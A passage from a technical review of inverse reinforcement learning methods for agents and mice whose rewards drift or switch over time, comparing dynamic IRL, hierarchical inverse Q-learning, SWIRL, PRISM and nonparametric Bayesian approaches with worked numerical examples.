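The algorithm relies on that last condition because it fits a single set of weights to all the trajectories together. For example, the weight on water at step 7 is the same in every run. The weights are shared because a single run contains too little evidence to estimate them. Ashwood and colleagues say that the method needs over a hundred trajectories.

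The cost appears when different runs change goal at different times. Suppose that every mouse switches abruptly from wanting water to wanting home, and that the switch is equally likely to come at any step from 1 to 10. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every mouse face the junction at every step. At step 1, a tenth of the mice have switched, at step 2 two tenths have, and so on until all of them have switched at step 10:

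| Step | Share still wanting water | Share going left | Inferred log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.82 | +1.5 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.66 | +0.7 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.34 | −0.7 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.18 | −1.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.10 | −2.2 |

The share of mice wanting water falls in a straight line, and the inferred preference shifts smoothly from water to home. A drifting reward perfectly fits the share going left at every step, but it implies that the typical mouse at step 5 wants water and home equally, although no mouse in the group ever wanted them equally. As with pooling, more data wouldn't correct this.

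The evidence against drift is again in the order of each mouse's choices. If all the mice drifted together, a mouse would go the same way at steps 5 and 6 with probability 0.50. With abrupt switches, the probability is 0.76, because the goal is the same at both steps nine times out of ten. A researcher could check this by counting how often mice go the same way at both steps, but the fitting procedure cannot use this evidence because the model contains nothing that differs between runs.

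Ashwood and colleagues dealt with the problem by selecting their data. For the real mice, they first grouped trajectories by edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another, in part to find trajectories "with a similar time course". From one group of ten thirsty mice, which had each made over a hundred trips into the maze, they kept 200 trajectories in total.

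Selection narrows the spread of switching times, which reduces the averaging but doesn't remove it. Switches spread over three steps still look like a three-step slope. The fitted curve also describes only the selected trips, the ones that most resembled each other.

### When the simulated agent really switches

Zhu and colleagues tested the drift model on an agent whose goal changes abruptly and compared it with their own switching method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning. The agent starts in one corner of a 5 × 5 grid and heads for the opposite corner. Each move succeeds 90 percent of the time. Whenever the agent hits a barrier, it changes goal with probability 0.3. If it is still on the grid at step 8, it gives up with probability 0.5 and returns to the start. An episode ends when the agent reaches either corner.

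They generated 1,024 trajectories and fitted both methods to datasets of various sizes, using five-fold cross-validation. They varied σ from 0.01 to 10 because a large σ should let the drift model approximate a jump.

With two modes and enough data, the switching method predicted held-out choices almost as well as the agent's true policy did. Adding a second goal map to the drift model helped only a little, and with enough trajectories the value of σ hardly mattered. The switching method also matched the true probability that the agent had given up by each time step. The drift model's estimate was too high early on and too low after step 8, roughly as expected when a smooth curve is fitted to an abrupt change.

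The errors for the two goals are less one-sided. Zhu and colleagues computed how valuable each state is under the true reward, once for the agent's own policy and once for the learned policy, and took the mean squared difference. Lower is better:

- **Heading for the destination:** The drift model had an error of 2.97 with σ set to 0.1, and the switching method had an error of 5.58.
- **Giving up:** The switching method had an error of 6.39, and the drift model did badly.

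The drift model recovered one of the two goals with about half the error of the method designed for switching. This is its best case, because Zhu and colleagues report the error for a well-chosen σ, and a researcher who didn't know the true reward couldn't use this error to choose σ. The result still makes sense, because every episode begins with the agent heading for the destination, so the early steps reflect almost nothing but that goal. The agents give up at different times, and some never do, so there is no step at which all the remaining agents are heading back.

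Zhu and colleagues conclude that the drift model struggles with abrupt changes and that a larger σ helps little. The results support the second claim, but the fact that all runs share the same weights at each step explains it better than smoothness does. At σ = 10, the weights can jump almost freely, but they must still jump at the same step in every run. If two agents are on the same cell at step 9, one still heading for the destination and the other on its way back, the drift model gives both the same action probabilities at every value of σ.

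A small σ also matters less than one might expect, because the penalty for a jump counts once while the evidence for it adds up over all the trajectories. With about 820 training trajectories and σ = 0.1, a jump of 1 adds a penalty of 50, or 0.06 per trajectory. Even at σ = 0.01, the algorithm can make the map ten times larger and the jump ten times smaller, which brings the jump penalty back to 50 unless the penalty on the maps prevents it.

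The comparison is also hard to interpret because the drift model's reward is always a mixture, so the model doesn't assign a separate policy to each goal. To score it goal by goal, Zhu and colleagues apparently treated each goal map as a complete reward, although other combinations of the maps could replace them and give the same mixed reward with adjusted weights. This may explain some of the error on the second goal.

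The methods differ in more than how the reward changes, since the switching method predicted better even when both had only one reward. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to its closed-form solution, which avoids the errors of a gradual search. Another possible reason is that their rewards depend on the action as well as the state. This gives them 125 values, enough to match the action frequencies of a pooled mixture of two goals, which a goal map can't do with only 25.

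A fair test of drift against switching would use the same kind of reward and the same solver for both, and would let the drifting weights differ between runs. The experiment is good evidence that a single shared time course fails when agents' rewards change at different times. It is weaker evidence on whether the change within a single agent is better described as abrupt or gradual.

### Following a reward in real time

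The methods described so far analyze a complete recording. In *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, Krishnamurthy and Yin (2021) instead update an estimate of the reward as each observation arrives, and study whether the estimate can track a reward that jumps.

Their observer also watches a different kind of agent, one that is still learning and repeatedly adjusts a set of numerical parameters to increase its expected reward, as a radar might keep tuning its settings. The reward here is a score for a whole set of parameters, not for a place or an action. Each adjustment is a noisy step in the direction that increases the reward, so the observer can estimate the slope of the reward at that point by subtracting two successive settings.

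The observer maintains a guess of its own and moves it as follows:

1. It takes the slope revealed by the agent's latest adjustment.
2. It gives this slope a large weight if the agent's settings are close to the current guess and a small one if they are far away.
3. It moves the guess uphill by that amount, with a correction for where agents tend to start, and adds random noise.

The noise is added deliberately so that the guess keeps moving across all the settings instead of settling on the one with the highest reward. In the long run, it visits each setting with a frequency proportional to exp(βR), where R is the reward there and β is the ratio of the agent's step size to the observer's. The logarithm of the visit counts therefore gives the reward, up to a scale factor and an additive constant. This way of sampling with noisy uphill steps is called Langevin dynamics.

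Algorithms of this kind often use steps that shrink over time, so that the estimate converges. Krishnamurthy and Yin keep the step size constant, which helps when the reward changes. For example, suppose the quantity being averaged jumps to a new value after 100 observations. Ten observations later, an ordinary average has moved only 9 percent of the way to the new value, while an average that always moves a tenth of the way toward the latest observation has moved 65 percent. But the
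 second average never converges. Even if nothing changes, it stays about as noisy as an ordinary average of 19 observations.

For the analysis, the reward jumps between a finite number of functions according to a Markov chain that neither the agents nor the observer know. What the observer ends up estimating depends on the speed of the jumps compared with the speed of its own updates:

- If the jumps are much slower, the estimator behaves as though the reward were constant.
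- If the two speeds are comparable, the estimate follows a random process whose direction switches whenever the reward does.
- If the jumps are much faster, the estimator sees only one average reward, with each function weighted by the share of time it is active.

The last case is a slightly milder form of the pooling problem. The observer averages slopes instead of choice probabilities, so it recovers the true time-weighted average rather than a weaker preference.

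The estimator doesn't need a list of modes or an assumption about how many there are. However, the result holds in the limit as the step size shrinks toward zero, so it doesn't give the number of observations an observer needs after a jump. This matters in practice in the middle case, because the visit counts reveal a reward only if the guess has time to explore before the next jump. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) presents the same method for identifying an adversary's adaptive sensors and still lists finite-sample analysis as future work.

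The method is also hard to apply to a mouse, because a researcher can see which way the mouse turns but not the small adjustments it makes to its policy while learning.

### Motifs and continuous movement

Goal maps need a list of places and a separate reward for each place in each map. Ashwood and colleagues acknowledge that this may not scale to large state spaces. There is also no ready-made list of places for an animal that moves freely. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, replace the maps with features learned from how the animal moves.

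They call these features motifs. Each state and action gets a list of numbers, φ(s, a), chosen so that a weighted sum of them predicts which state comes next. This choice has a convenient consequence. If the motifs determine the probabilities of the next state, then the expected value of whatever follows an action is also a weighted sum of the motifs. If the reward is a weighted sum of them as well, so is the soft Q-function:

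r(s, a, t) = φ(s, a) · w(t) and Q(s, a, t) = φ(s, a) · u(t)

The researchers first learn the motifs from the transitions, then find the policy weights u(t) that make the recorded actions most probable. These differ from the reward weights w(t) by the discounted value of the future, so the researchers subtract that value to get w(t). Several motifs can be active at once. For smoothly changing behavior, the policy weights follow the same kind of random walk as in dynamic inverse reinforcement learning.

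Wang and colleagues tested how well their algorithm recovered known rewards on a 3 × 3 grid with nine tasks, one for reaching each cell. The recovered rewards correlated at 0.96 with the true ones. But the algorithm was given the task for each episode, so the test didn't measure whether it could detect a change in reward. The model also had 64 motifs for only 36 combinations of state and action, so it could represent almost any reward. Eight components accounted for most of the variation in the motifs, as would be expected if the motifs only recorded which of the nine cells an action leads to. In that case, they work much like goal maps.

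For continuous movement, they used recordings of freely moving mice, with the positions of eight body parts as the state and their velocities as the action, sampled 30 times a second. They estimated new policy weights for each test recording, so different recordings didn't have to share a time course. This avoids the averaging problem but leaves much less data for each weight. A clip of 250 frames has 16,000 policy weights and only 4,000 measured velocity components, so the estimates depend heavily on the smoothness and sparsity penalties.

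Wang and colleagues didn't recover rewards from these recordings. The subtraction requires the soft value of each state, which involves a sum over all possible actions, and they could not compute that sum for continuous velocities. The drifting weights they report for continuous behavior are therefore policy weights, which combine immediate reward with the reward the mouse expects later. A rising weight on a turning motif could mean that turning has become rewarding in itself, or that the mouse now wants something it has to turn to reach.

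## What triggers a switch: place, history and memory

A mouse that has just drunk is much more likely to lose interest in water than one still on its way to the spout. The Markov chain in hierarchical inverse Q-learning leaves out this difference, because its chance of a switch depends only on the current mode. Other transition rules also depend on where the mouse is or what it has done so far. A better rule can predict when the goal will change and help identify the goal at steps where the action fits two goals equally well.

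### What a memoryless chain gets wrong

Suppose a mouse always becomes thirsty ten steps from the water and always changes its goal on arrival, so that every water segment lasts exactly ten steps. A Markov chain fitted to perfectly labeled data would put the chance of leaving the water mode at 0.1 per step. This gives the right average duration but the wrong distribution. Under the fitted chain, the mouse leaves the water mode before its tenth step with probability 1 − 0.9⁹ = 0.61, and the most probable duration is one step.

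*Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (Linderman, Blei and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated this failure in a model of movement. The researchers simulated a point moving around an oval track under four modes, each with its own rule of motion. A standard model with memoryless switching generated paths that looked nothing like the original ones. When the researchers let the switching probabilities depend on the point's position, the generated paths went around the track periodically, as the originals did.

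A memoryless chain can still label a recording well, because the actions also provide evidence about the mode. The memoryless assumption causes the most error in prediction and in stretches where the actions fit several goals.

Nguyen and colleagues made switching depend on place, or on outside events such as a new toll. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) later combined place-dependent switching with rewards that depend on the recent path. Sheng and colleagues replaced the transition table with a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step.

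| The next mode depends on | A trigger it can represent | A trigger it misses | Used by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The last mode | None, only an average duration | Reaching the water | Zhu and colleagues |
| The last mode and the current place | Reaching the water | Having drunk 50 steps ago | Nguyen and colleagues, Ke and colleagues |
| The last mode and a fixed window of places | Having left the water a few steps ago | Anything before the window | None of these methods |
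| A learned summary of the whole past | Hitting a third barrier | Whatever the network fails to learn | Sheng and colleagues |

The third row is empty because the best-known method with a fixed window of history, by Ke and colleagues, doesn't use the window for switching. The window affects only the rewards and policies, although Sheng and colleagues describe the method as handling mode transitions through it.

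### SWIRL

Ke and colleagues' method, SWIRL (switching inverse reinforcement learning), uses the mode transition rule P(z′ | z, s), the probability that the next mode is z′ when the mouse is in mode z at place s. For example, the probability of leaving the water mode can be high at the water spout and close to zero in the corridor.

Ke and colleagues argue that a mouse's place also indicates how much time has passed, since a mouse far from the spout has probably been away for a while and may be getting thirsty again. Place is a rough substitute for memory, because the rule gives two mice at the same place in the same mode the same chance of switching, even if one drank 10 steps ago and the other 100.

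Within each mode, the reward and policy can depend on the mouse's last L places, counting the current one, so L = 1 is the ordinary case. With L = 2, the reward for being at the spout can be high when the mouse has just arrived and low when it was already there one step earlier. To compute a policy, SWIRL treats each possible sequence of L places as a single state, which turns the problem back into an ordinary Markov decision process.

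SWIRL fits all this by expectation-maximization. Apart from terms for the start of the recording and for the known behavior of the environment, the M-step maximizes:

Σ P(z_t = z | demonstration) · log π_z(a_t | last L places), summed over steps t and modes z

\+ Σ P(z_t = z, z_t+1 = z′ | demonstration) · log P(z′ | z, s_t), summed over steps t and pairs of modes

The first sum is larger when the policies make the recorded actions more probable, and the second is larger when the switching probabilities better match the inferred switches. The E-step is again the forward-backward algorithm, except that the chance of staying in a mode now varies with the place. The M-step improves the rewards by gradient ascent, which requires differentiating through 100 rounds of the soft Q-function calculation. Like the earlier methods, SWIRL computes each mode's policy as if that mode would last forever.

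### The link to models of movement

Neuroscientists often segment animal behavior with an autoregressive hidden Markov model. It has hidden modes too, but each mode directly predicts the animal's next state from its current one, p(s′ | s, z), with no reward involved. SWIRL makes the same prediction in two stages, by way of the action:

p(s′ | s, z) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · π_z(a | s), summed over the actions a

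If every action leads to exactly one next state, and no two actions lead to the same one, the next state reveals the action. The sum then has a single term, so p(s′ | s, z) is the policy. Ke and colleagues conclude that the hidden Markov model performs the same task as SWIRL by copying behavior, without learning what the animal wants. Letting the switching probabilities depend on place corresponds to the recurrent version that Linderman and colleagues introduced.

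Ke and colleagues call SWIRL the more general of the two models. It is more general in how it treats the environment, since it allows actions to have uncertain results, but it tends to be more restrictive about policies. A model that copies behavior can learn a separate habit at every place in the maze, whereas a reward for reaching the water implies which way to go from each place. This restriction is useful when data are scarce, and it disappears if the reward can take any value for every state and action.

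### Water that pays once per visit

Ke and colleagues tested SWIRL on a simulated agent in a 5 × 5 grid that alternates between a home mode and a water mode. In the home mode, the agent gets a reward for being in the home cell. In the water mode, it gets a reward for arriving at the water from elsewhere and another for leaving, but none for staying, to imitate a real spout that doesn't dispense water again immediately. The agent is more likely to switch to the home mode after visiting the water, and to the water mode after returning home.

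They generated 200 trajectories of 500 steps, fitted the models to 80 percent of them and tested on the rest. Besides a single-reward model, they compared four variants of SWIRL:

| Variant | Switching depends on place | Places in the reward | Recovered the segments | Recovered the reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I-1 | No | 1 | Less accurately, with more variation | No |
| I-2 | No | 2 | Less accurately, with more variation | No |
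| S-1 | Yes | 1 | Yes | No |
| S-2 | Yes | 2 | Yes | Yes |

All four predicted held-out behavior better than the single-reward model, and S-2 did best on every measure. Only S-2 recovered the rewards accurately.

Ke and colleagues treat I-1 as equivalent to Zhu and colleagues' method and S-1 as equivalent to Nguyen and colleagues', but the methods match only approximately. I-1 finds its rewards by gradient ascent, while Zhu and colleagues' method uses linear equations. In Nguyen and colleagues' model, a driver who reaches a toll can change goal before choosing a route there, while in SWIRL the place affects the mode only from the next step. But because the four variants share a solver, comparing them isolates the effects of place and history better than comparing the published algorithms would.

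The results from Ke and colleagues suggest that good segmentation depends on modelling switches as place-dependent. The two variants that segment well both do this, and the simulated agent also switches this way. Ke and colleagues instead attribute the poor segmentation of I-1 and I-2 to a reward that the agent receives once per visit. But I-2 segments badly even though it can represent that reward, and S-1 segments well without being able to represent it.

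They also tested S-2 on corrupted data by randomly permuting some of the states and actions in the training set. The results remained accurate with less than 10 percent corruption, were still reasonable between 10 and 30 percent, and deteriorated beyond 30 percent. However, random errors are fairly benign because they don't favor any particular goal. A real mouse that always stops to groom in the same corner would produce a systematic error, and the algorithm could wrongly infer a reward in that corner.

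### Does the agent need to remember anything?

The water reward depends on two places, but the agent needs no memory to maximize it. When the agent chooses an action, its previous place has already determined the reward it gets for being where it is, and no action can change that. The choice affects only later rewards, and the first of these depends on the current place and the next one. The best policy is therefore a function of the current place alone, and the same behavior follows from an ordinary reward for actions:

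r′(s, a) = γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · r(s, s′), summed over the possible next places s′

Here r(s, s′) is the original reward for having moved from s to s′. The new reward function rewards the agent for stepping onto the water cell and for stepping off it. In general, if the reward depends on the last L places and not on the current action, the policy depends only on the last L − 1 places.

The one-place variants apparently had rewards that depended only on place, since Ke and colleagues say that they focus on state-only rewards. If so, the experiment shows that such rewards are too restrictive when water is delivered once per visit, but not that a method needs a window of history. Zhu and colleagues' rewards, which depend on the state and action, could produce the same policy in each mode without one.

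### The cost of a longer window

Sheng and colleagues object that the number of possible windows grows exponentially with their length. The maze with 127 places has 127² = 16,129 possible windows of length two and about 260 million of length four.

Most of these combinations can never occur, because a mouse can't jump across the maze. Each place has four actions, and each action leads to one next place, so at most 127 × 4 = 508 windows of two places are possible, and at most 8,128 windows of four. Ke and colleagues fitted a model with a window of four in two to three hours on a graphics processor. Models with a window of two took 15 to 30 minutes on a different graphics processor.

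Even if we count only the windows that can occur, each additional step can multiply their number by four, so a window that reaches back to a drink 50 steps ago is impractical. Longer windows also leave less data for each state. In a task where mice repeatedly chose between two spouts, Zhu and colleagues defined the state by the choices and outcomes of the last few trials. Each trial has four possible combinations, so a window of three has 64 states and a window of five has 1,024. A single-reward model predicted held-out choices best with a window of three and overfitted with longer ones.

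A window of recent states mostly stores irrelevant details of the path. Remembering whether the mouse has drunk recently may be enough to predict thirst. A reward machine stores this kind of information compactly, as a small set of nodes with rules for moving between them when certain events occur. Drinking, for example, could move the machine from a "thirsty" node to a "sated" one with different rewards. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) considers how to infer such a machine when the observer does not see the rewards, nodes or events. Several machines can make the same policy optimal, so the inference can only identify a set of equivalent machines.

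### PRISM and its recurrent network

Sheng and colleagues instead train a neural network to decide which parts of the past matter. Their method, PRISM, has a set of reward functions, one per mode, and a recurrent network that estimates which mode is active. In the experiments with a small number of places, each step works like this:

1. The network takes in the current place and action, each encoded as a list of numbers.
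2. It combines them with its hidden state, another list of numbers that summarizes the steps so far, and updates that state.
3. It outputs a probability f_t(k) for each mode k.
4. The algorithm multiplies each f_t(k) by the probability that mode k's policy gives to the recorded action, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

The last item gives the posterior probability of each mode:

P(z_t = k | demonstration) = f_t(k) · π_k(a_t | s_t) / Σ f_t(j) · π_j(a_t | s_t), summed over the modes j

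The M-step trains the network to match these posteriors. It also refits each mode's reward using Kalweit and colleagues' linear equations, weighting each step by its posterior. Zhu and colleagues used the same equations but sampled steps instead of weighting them. A network for four modes has about 50,000 parameters, while a Markov chain with four modes needs only 12 switching probabilities.

### What independence gains and loses

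In PRISM, the modes at different steps are independent given the network's inputs, so the E-step can compute the posterior for each step separately, without the forward and backward sweeps. The computation per step grows with the number of modes K instead of with K².

For three modes, that means 3 terms per step instead of 9. The saving hardly matters here. In Sheng and colleagues' timings for the maze with 127 places, the whole E-step takes 0.03 seconds of a 1.92-second iteration, while solving for the three rewards takes 1.8 seconds.

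Memory doesn't require independence either. The chance of moving from one mode to another could depend on the network's summary of the past, and the forward-backward algorithm would still work because the summary is computed from recorded data. Sheng and colleagues tried a related version in which the next mode depends on the last mode and the previous observation. They report that it predicted about as well but gave rewards that were harder to interpret.

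Because of this independence, later actions can't correct earlier labels. In the worked example with goals A and B, the forward-backward algorithm lowered the probability of A at the second step from 0.74 to 0.42 because of the action that followed. PRISM with a recurrent network can't make this correction, since its posterior for step 2 uses nothing after that step. However, a trained network could label each step as it happens. Sheng and colleagues list real-time monitoring as something PRISM can't yet do, but the obstacle is in the training, which needs complete recordings.

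PRISM also has no built-in tendency for a mode to last. If the network outputs 0.5 for each of two modes over ten steps, the model treats the mouse's goal at each step as an independent coin flip. To represent a goal that persists, the network has to learn from the data that a mouse that has been heading for water will probably continue.

Two penalties can encourage modes to persist during training. One is proportional to how much the mode probabilities change from one step to the next. The other uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, which grows faster for large changes. With two modes, if the probability of one drops from 0.9 to 0.1 in a single step, the first penalty is 0.8 and the second is 1.76, before weighting. If the same change is spread evenly over ten steps, the first penalty still adds up to 0.8, but the second adds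 up to only 0.18. Sheng and colleagues used both penalties only for the mouse maze. In all their other experiments, persistence had to come from the network's memory alone.

### An action that helps predict itself

The network's input at each step includes the action the model is supposed to predict. This is harmless for labeling a recording, but it's a serious problem for measuring how well the model predicts.

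At the junction, a mouse goes left with probability 0.9 when it wants water and 0.1 when it wants to go home. Suppose the network outputs "water" whenever its input shows that the mouse went left, and "home" whenever it shows that the mouse went right. The model then gives the recorded action a probability of 0.9, whichever way the mouse went. These can't be genuine predictions, because the probabilities of left and right add up to 1.8.

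This scores −0.15 bits per decision. A model that knew both rewards and the mouse's true goal at every pass would score only −0.47, so the network would appear to predict better than that model. The network would also score −0.15 for a mouse that chose at random.

Training pushes the network to match the mode to the action, because this raises the likelihood, while the smoothness penalties push against it. If Sheng and colleagues computed their test scores from the model's likelihood with these inputs, the scores aren't comparable with those of Markov-chain methods, which predict each action from earlier data. The version that uses only the previous observation avoids the problem, and its similar score suggests the effect may be small in practice. But Sheng and colleagues call that experiment preliminary and give no numbers for it.

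### An agent that gets frustrated

To test whether PRISM can learn a trigger that builds up over time, Sheng and colleagues simulated an agent with a hidden frustration counter. As in Zhu and colleagues' gridworld, the agent either heads for a destination in one corner or gives up and heads for the opposite corner. Each time the agent meets a barrier, the counter c goes up by one and the agent changes its goal with probability min(0.15c, 0.9). This probability rises from 0.15 at the first barrier to 0.9 from the sixth on. The counter returns to zero after a change of goal.

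The experiment used 1,024 generated trajectories and five-fold cross-validation. PRISM had the highest test log-likelihood, and Zhu and colleagues' method was a close second. In an example trajectory, PRISM's probability of giving up followed the hidden counter and rose sharply after repeated barriers.

A different measure avoids the problem with the network's input, because it evaluates the policy learned for each mode separately. It is nearly the same error in state values that Zhu and colleagues used to compare drift with switching, and lower is better:

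| Method | Number of rewards | Error, heading for the destination | Error, giving up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM | 2 | 2.40 ± 0.37 | 5.60 ± 0.45 |
| Hierarchical inverse Q-learning | 2 | 2.51 ± 0.13 | 6.12 ± 0.38 |
| Single reward from linear equations | 1 | 2.06 ± 0.02 | 6.74 ± 0.00 |
| Maximum causal entropy IRL | 1 | 5.32 ± 0.00 | 6.67 ± 0.00 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 1 | 6.61 ± 0.00 | 6.76 ± 0.00 |

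Sheng and colleagues write that PRISM has the lowest error for both goals, but in their table, a single reward fitted with PRISM's linear equations has a lower error for the agent heading to the destination. This is probably because most of the recorded steps come from agents with that goal, so a single reward describes it well, while the methods with two rewards have to divide the data and sometimes do so wrongly.

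PRISM has the lowest error for giving up, though only 17 percent below the single reward's. Its advantage over hierarchical inverse Q-learning is 0.11 for the destination, well within the variation between folds, and 0.52 for giving up, slightly larger than that variation.

Sheng and colleagues explain the difference for giving up by the counter, which a memoryless chain can't represent. But the chain in hierarchical inverse Q-learning also ignores place, so it can't represent the simpler fact that the agent changes its goal only at barriers. A rule that knows where the barriers are but has no memory might do almost as well. The constant probability of 0.3 per barrier in Zhu and colleagues' gridworld is such a rule, and it is not very different from frustration:

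| Barriers met | Chance of still having the same goal, with frustration | The same, with a constant 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

SWIRL with L = 1 could represent the constant rule, and comparing it with PRISM would show how much the memory of earlier barriers adds. Sheng and colleagues didn't include SWIRL in this experiment, so the result doesn't show how much remembering the past helps beyond knowing where the agent is.

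## Choosing how many rewards there are

All the switching methods described so far need the number of modes, K, to be set in advance. The fit to the training data isn't enough to choose K, because adding a mode never makes the best fit worse. For example, a model with three modes can reproduce any model with two by making two of its modes identical.

With too few modes, at least one reward has to cover several goals, and the pooling problem returns. If a mouse alternates between seeking water, going home and exploring, a two-mode model might recover the water reward correctly but fit the other reward to a mixture of going home and exploring. With too many modes, the algorithm splits one goal into near-copies or assigns a mode to a brief quirk in behavior. Each reward is then estimated from fewer steps, and a change of mode doesn't necessarily mean the goal has changed.

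### Letting the data open new groups

Bayesian nonparametric methods set no limit on K and infer it together with the rewards. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, did this for whole demonstrations, each with one fixed reward. They used a Dirichlet process prior, which assigns a probability to every possible way of dividing the demonstrations into groups. If all the other demonstrations already have a group, the probabilities for the remaining demonstration X are:

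P(X joins group k) ∝ n_k · P(X | r_k)

P(X opens a new group) ∝ α · P(X | r_new)

Here n_k is the number of other demonstrations in group k, r_k is that group's reward, and r_new is a reward drawn from a prior over rewards. The concentration parameter α controls how likely a demonstration is to start a new group.

Take the junction from before, where the chance of going left is 0.9 for water and 0.1 for home. Suppose the water group has six runs, the home group has three, α is 1, and the randomly drawn reward happens to make the mouse indifferent. For a run with two lefts and two rights, the three weights are 6 × 0.9² × 0.1² = 0.049 for water, 3 × 0.1² × 0.9² = 0.024 for home, and 1 × 0.5⁴ = 0.063 for a new group. Dividing by their sum gives the middle row:

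| Run | Joins "water" | Joins "home" | Opens a new group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 lefts | 0.98 | Under 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 2 lefts, 2 rights | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| 12 lefts, then 8 rights | 0.02 | Under 0.001 | 0.98 |

Two-group clustering assigned the run in the last row to "water" with near certainty. The nonparametric method instead creates a group for indifferent mice, which fits the run better but is still incorrect.

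Choi and Kim's method did well when its assumption held. In a simulated highway task with three drivers and three runs each, it found an average of 3.1 or 3.3 groups, depending on the prior over rewards. The 2011 clustering method of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues did worse with the correct limit of three groups than with a limit of six, because it got stuck in solutions that merged different drivers.

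Choi and Kim also recorded four people playing a *Mario Bros* game in different styles, three times each, and their algorithm sorted the runs into five groups. They count one mistake, a coin collector's run that was placed in the expert's group. The algorithm also split the enemy killer's three runs between two groups, even though the rewards for both groups strongly favored killing enemies and disfavored collecting coins, so there were more groups than styles of play.

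The prior also favors some values of K over others. Before any behavior is observed, the i-th demonstration has probability α/(i − 1 + α) of opening a new group. With α = 1, the expected number of groups is about 5 for 100 demonstrations and about 10 for 10,000. Inferring K from the data therefore means combining the evidence with a prior under which the expected number of groups grows with the number of demonstrations.

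Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, reimplemented the approach and found that the number of groups also depended on when they stopped the algorithm. With two simulated experts and α = 5, it found two groups after 500 sweeps through the data and sorted every demonstration correctly, but a run of 300 sweeps ended with three groups. Raising α to 7 or 10 gave four. The study is small, but it shows that a nonparametric method can replace the choice of K with less noticeable choices, such as α and the number of sweeps.

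### Why single steps get too many labels

Michini and How (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same kind of prior to individual steps, so the goal could change within a demonstration. Each reward is positive at one place, the subgoal, and zero everywhere else. In a 20 × 20 grid, they simulated an agent that visited three subgoals in turn, and the algorithm found all three locations. It also handled an agent that travelled in a loop through four subgoals, whose path three single-reward methods couldn't fit.

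The algorithm ignores the order of the steps. Michini and How count this as an advantage because it lets the method handle loops without modification, but it also discards the evidence that goals persist.

Suppose 80 steps are in the water group and 20 in the home group, and a thirsty mouse takes a wrong turn at the junction. The weights for that step are 80 × 0.1 = 8 for water and 20 × 0.9 = 18 for home. If we ignore the small chance of a new group, the algorithm labels the step "home" with probability 0.69, even if the mouse was heading for water just before and after. The algorithm can therefore record a wrong turn as a one-step change of goal.

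Redundant groups make this worse. If the water group splits into two equal copies with the same reward, each water step fits both equally well, so its label is close to random. The labels then alternate rapidly even though the mouse's behavior doesn't change. Zhu and colleagues cite this as a reason to avoid Dirichlet process mixtures, which tend to create redundant modes and switch among them, making the results hard to interpret.

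### The sticky version

Surana and Srivastava (2014), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Switched Markov Decision Processes*, put the order back. They used a sticky hierarchical Dirichlet process, a prior for a hidden Markov model with an unlimited number of modes. "Hierarchical" means that all modes share one list of possible successors, so the mouse can return to an earlier goal. "Sticky" means that the prior adds extra weight to staying in the current mode. In the usual form of this prior, the probability of going from mode j to mode k is:

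P(k | j) ∝ n_jk + α · β_k + κ · [k = j]

Here n_jk counts the moves from j to k elsewhere in the labeled data, β_k is the overall popularity of mode k, and κ is the bonus for staying. The bracket equals 1 if k and j are the same mode and 0 otherwise. A mode that hasn't appeared yet has a count of zero but still gets a little weight from β.

Suppose that, under the current labels, ten transitions start in the water mode and six of them stay there, with α = 1 and β = 0.5 for water. Without the bonus, the chance of staying is 6.5/11 = 0.59. With a bonus of κ = 10, it is 16.5/21 = 0.79. As the data grow, the counts outweigh the bonus, so the estimated chance of staying can still be low for a mouse that switches often.

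Stickiness largely prevents the wrong turn from being labeled "home". If the chance of staying in either mode is 0.95 and the steps before and after the wrong turn are labeled "water", labeling the turn "home" requires two switches. Its weight is then 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.00225, compared with 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.09025 for "water", so the probability of "home" falls from 0.69 to 0.02. Alternating between two copies of the water mode becomes unlikely for the same reason. But two copies can still remain if each is used for a different long trip to the water, because this adds few switches.

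Surana and Srivastava demonstrated the method in a simulated surveillance scenario. It has influenced the animal studies less than one would expect given the problem it addresses, probably because it takes a lot of computation.

### The cost of sampling

These methods use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly makes random changes to the labels and rewards and collects the results as samples from the posterior. Most versions have to solve the agent's decision problem again to evaluate each proposed reward. Katupilla and Lakshminath needed 134 seconds for 500 sweeps over 20 demonstrations of 20 steps each, in a world with 100 places. Using eight parallel workers cut the time for 100 sweeps from 41 seconds to under 9, but it ruined the grouping because different workers produced slightly different estimates of the same reward, which were counted as separate groups.

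Michini and How avoid most of this computation. They allow only places the agent visited as subgoals, so they can solve one decision problem for each place in advance. In their comparison, this took 15 seconds. Each iteration then took 0.2 seconds, while the single-reward methods took 1.2 to 3.3 seconds per iteration. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) builds on the same idea of explaining complex behavior as a sequence of simple subgoals.

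When each reward is a single subgoal, K counts subgoals, and an agent with one reward function may need several. Michini and How also tested their method on an agent whose only reward was a weighted sum of distances to six places, and the method matched the agent's choices about as well as most of the single-reward methods did. Simpler rewards generally need more modes to explain the same behavior, so estimates of K from models with different kinds of reward aren't comparable.

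### Fitting several values of K and comparing them

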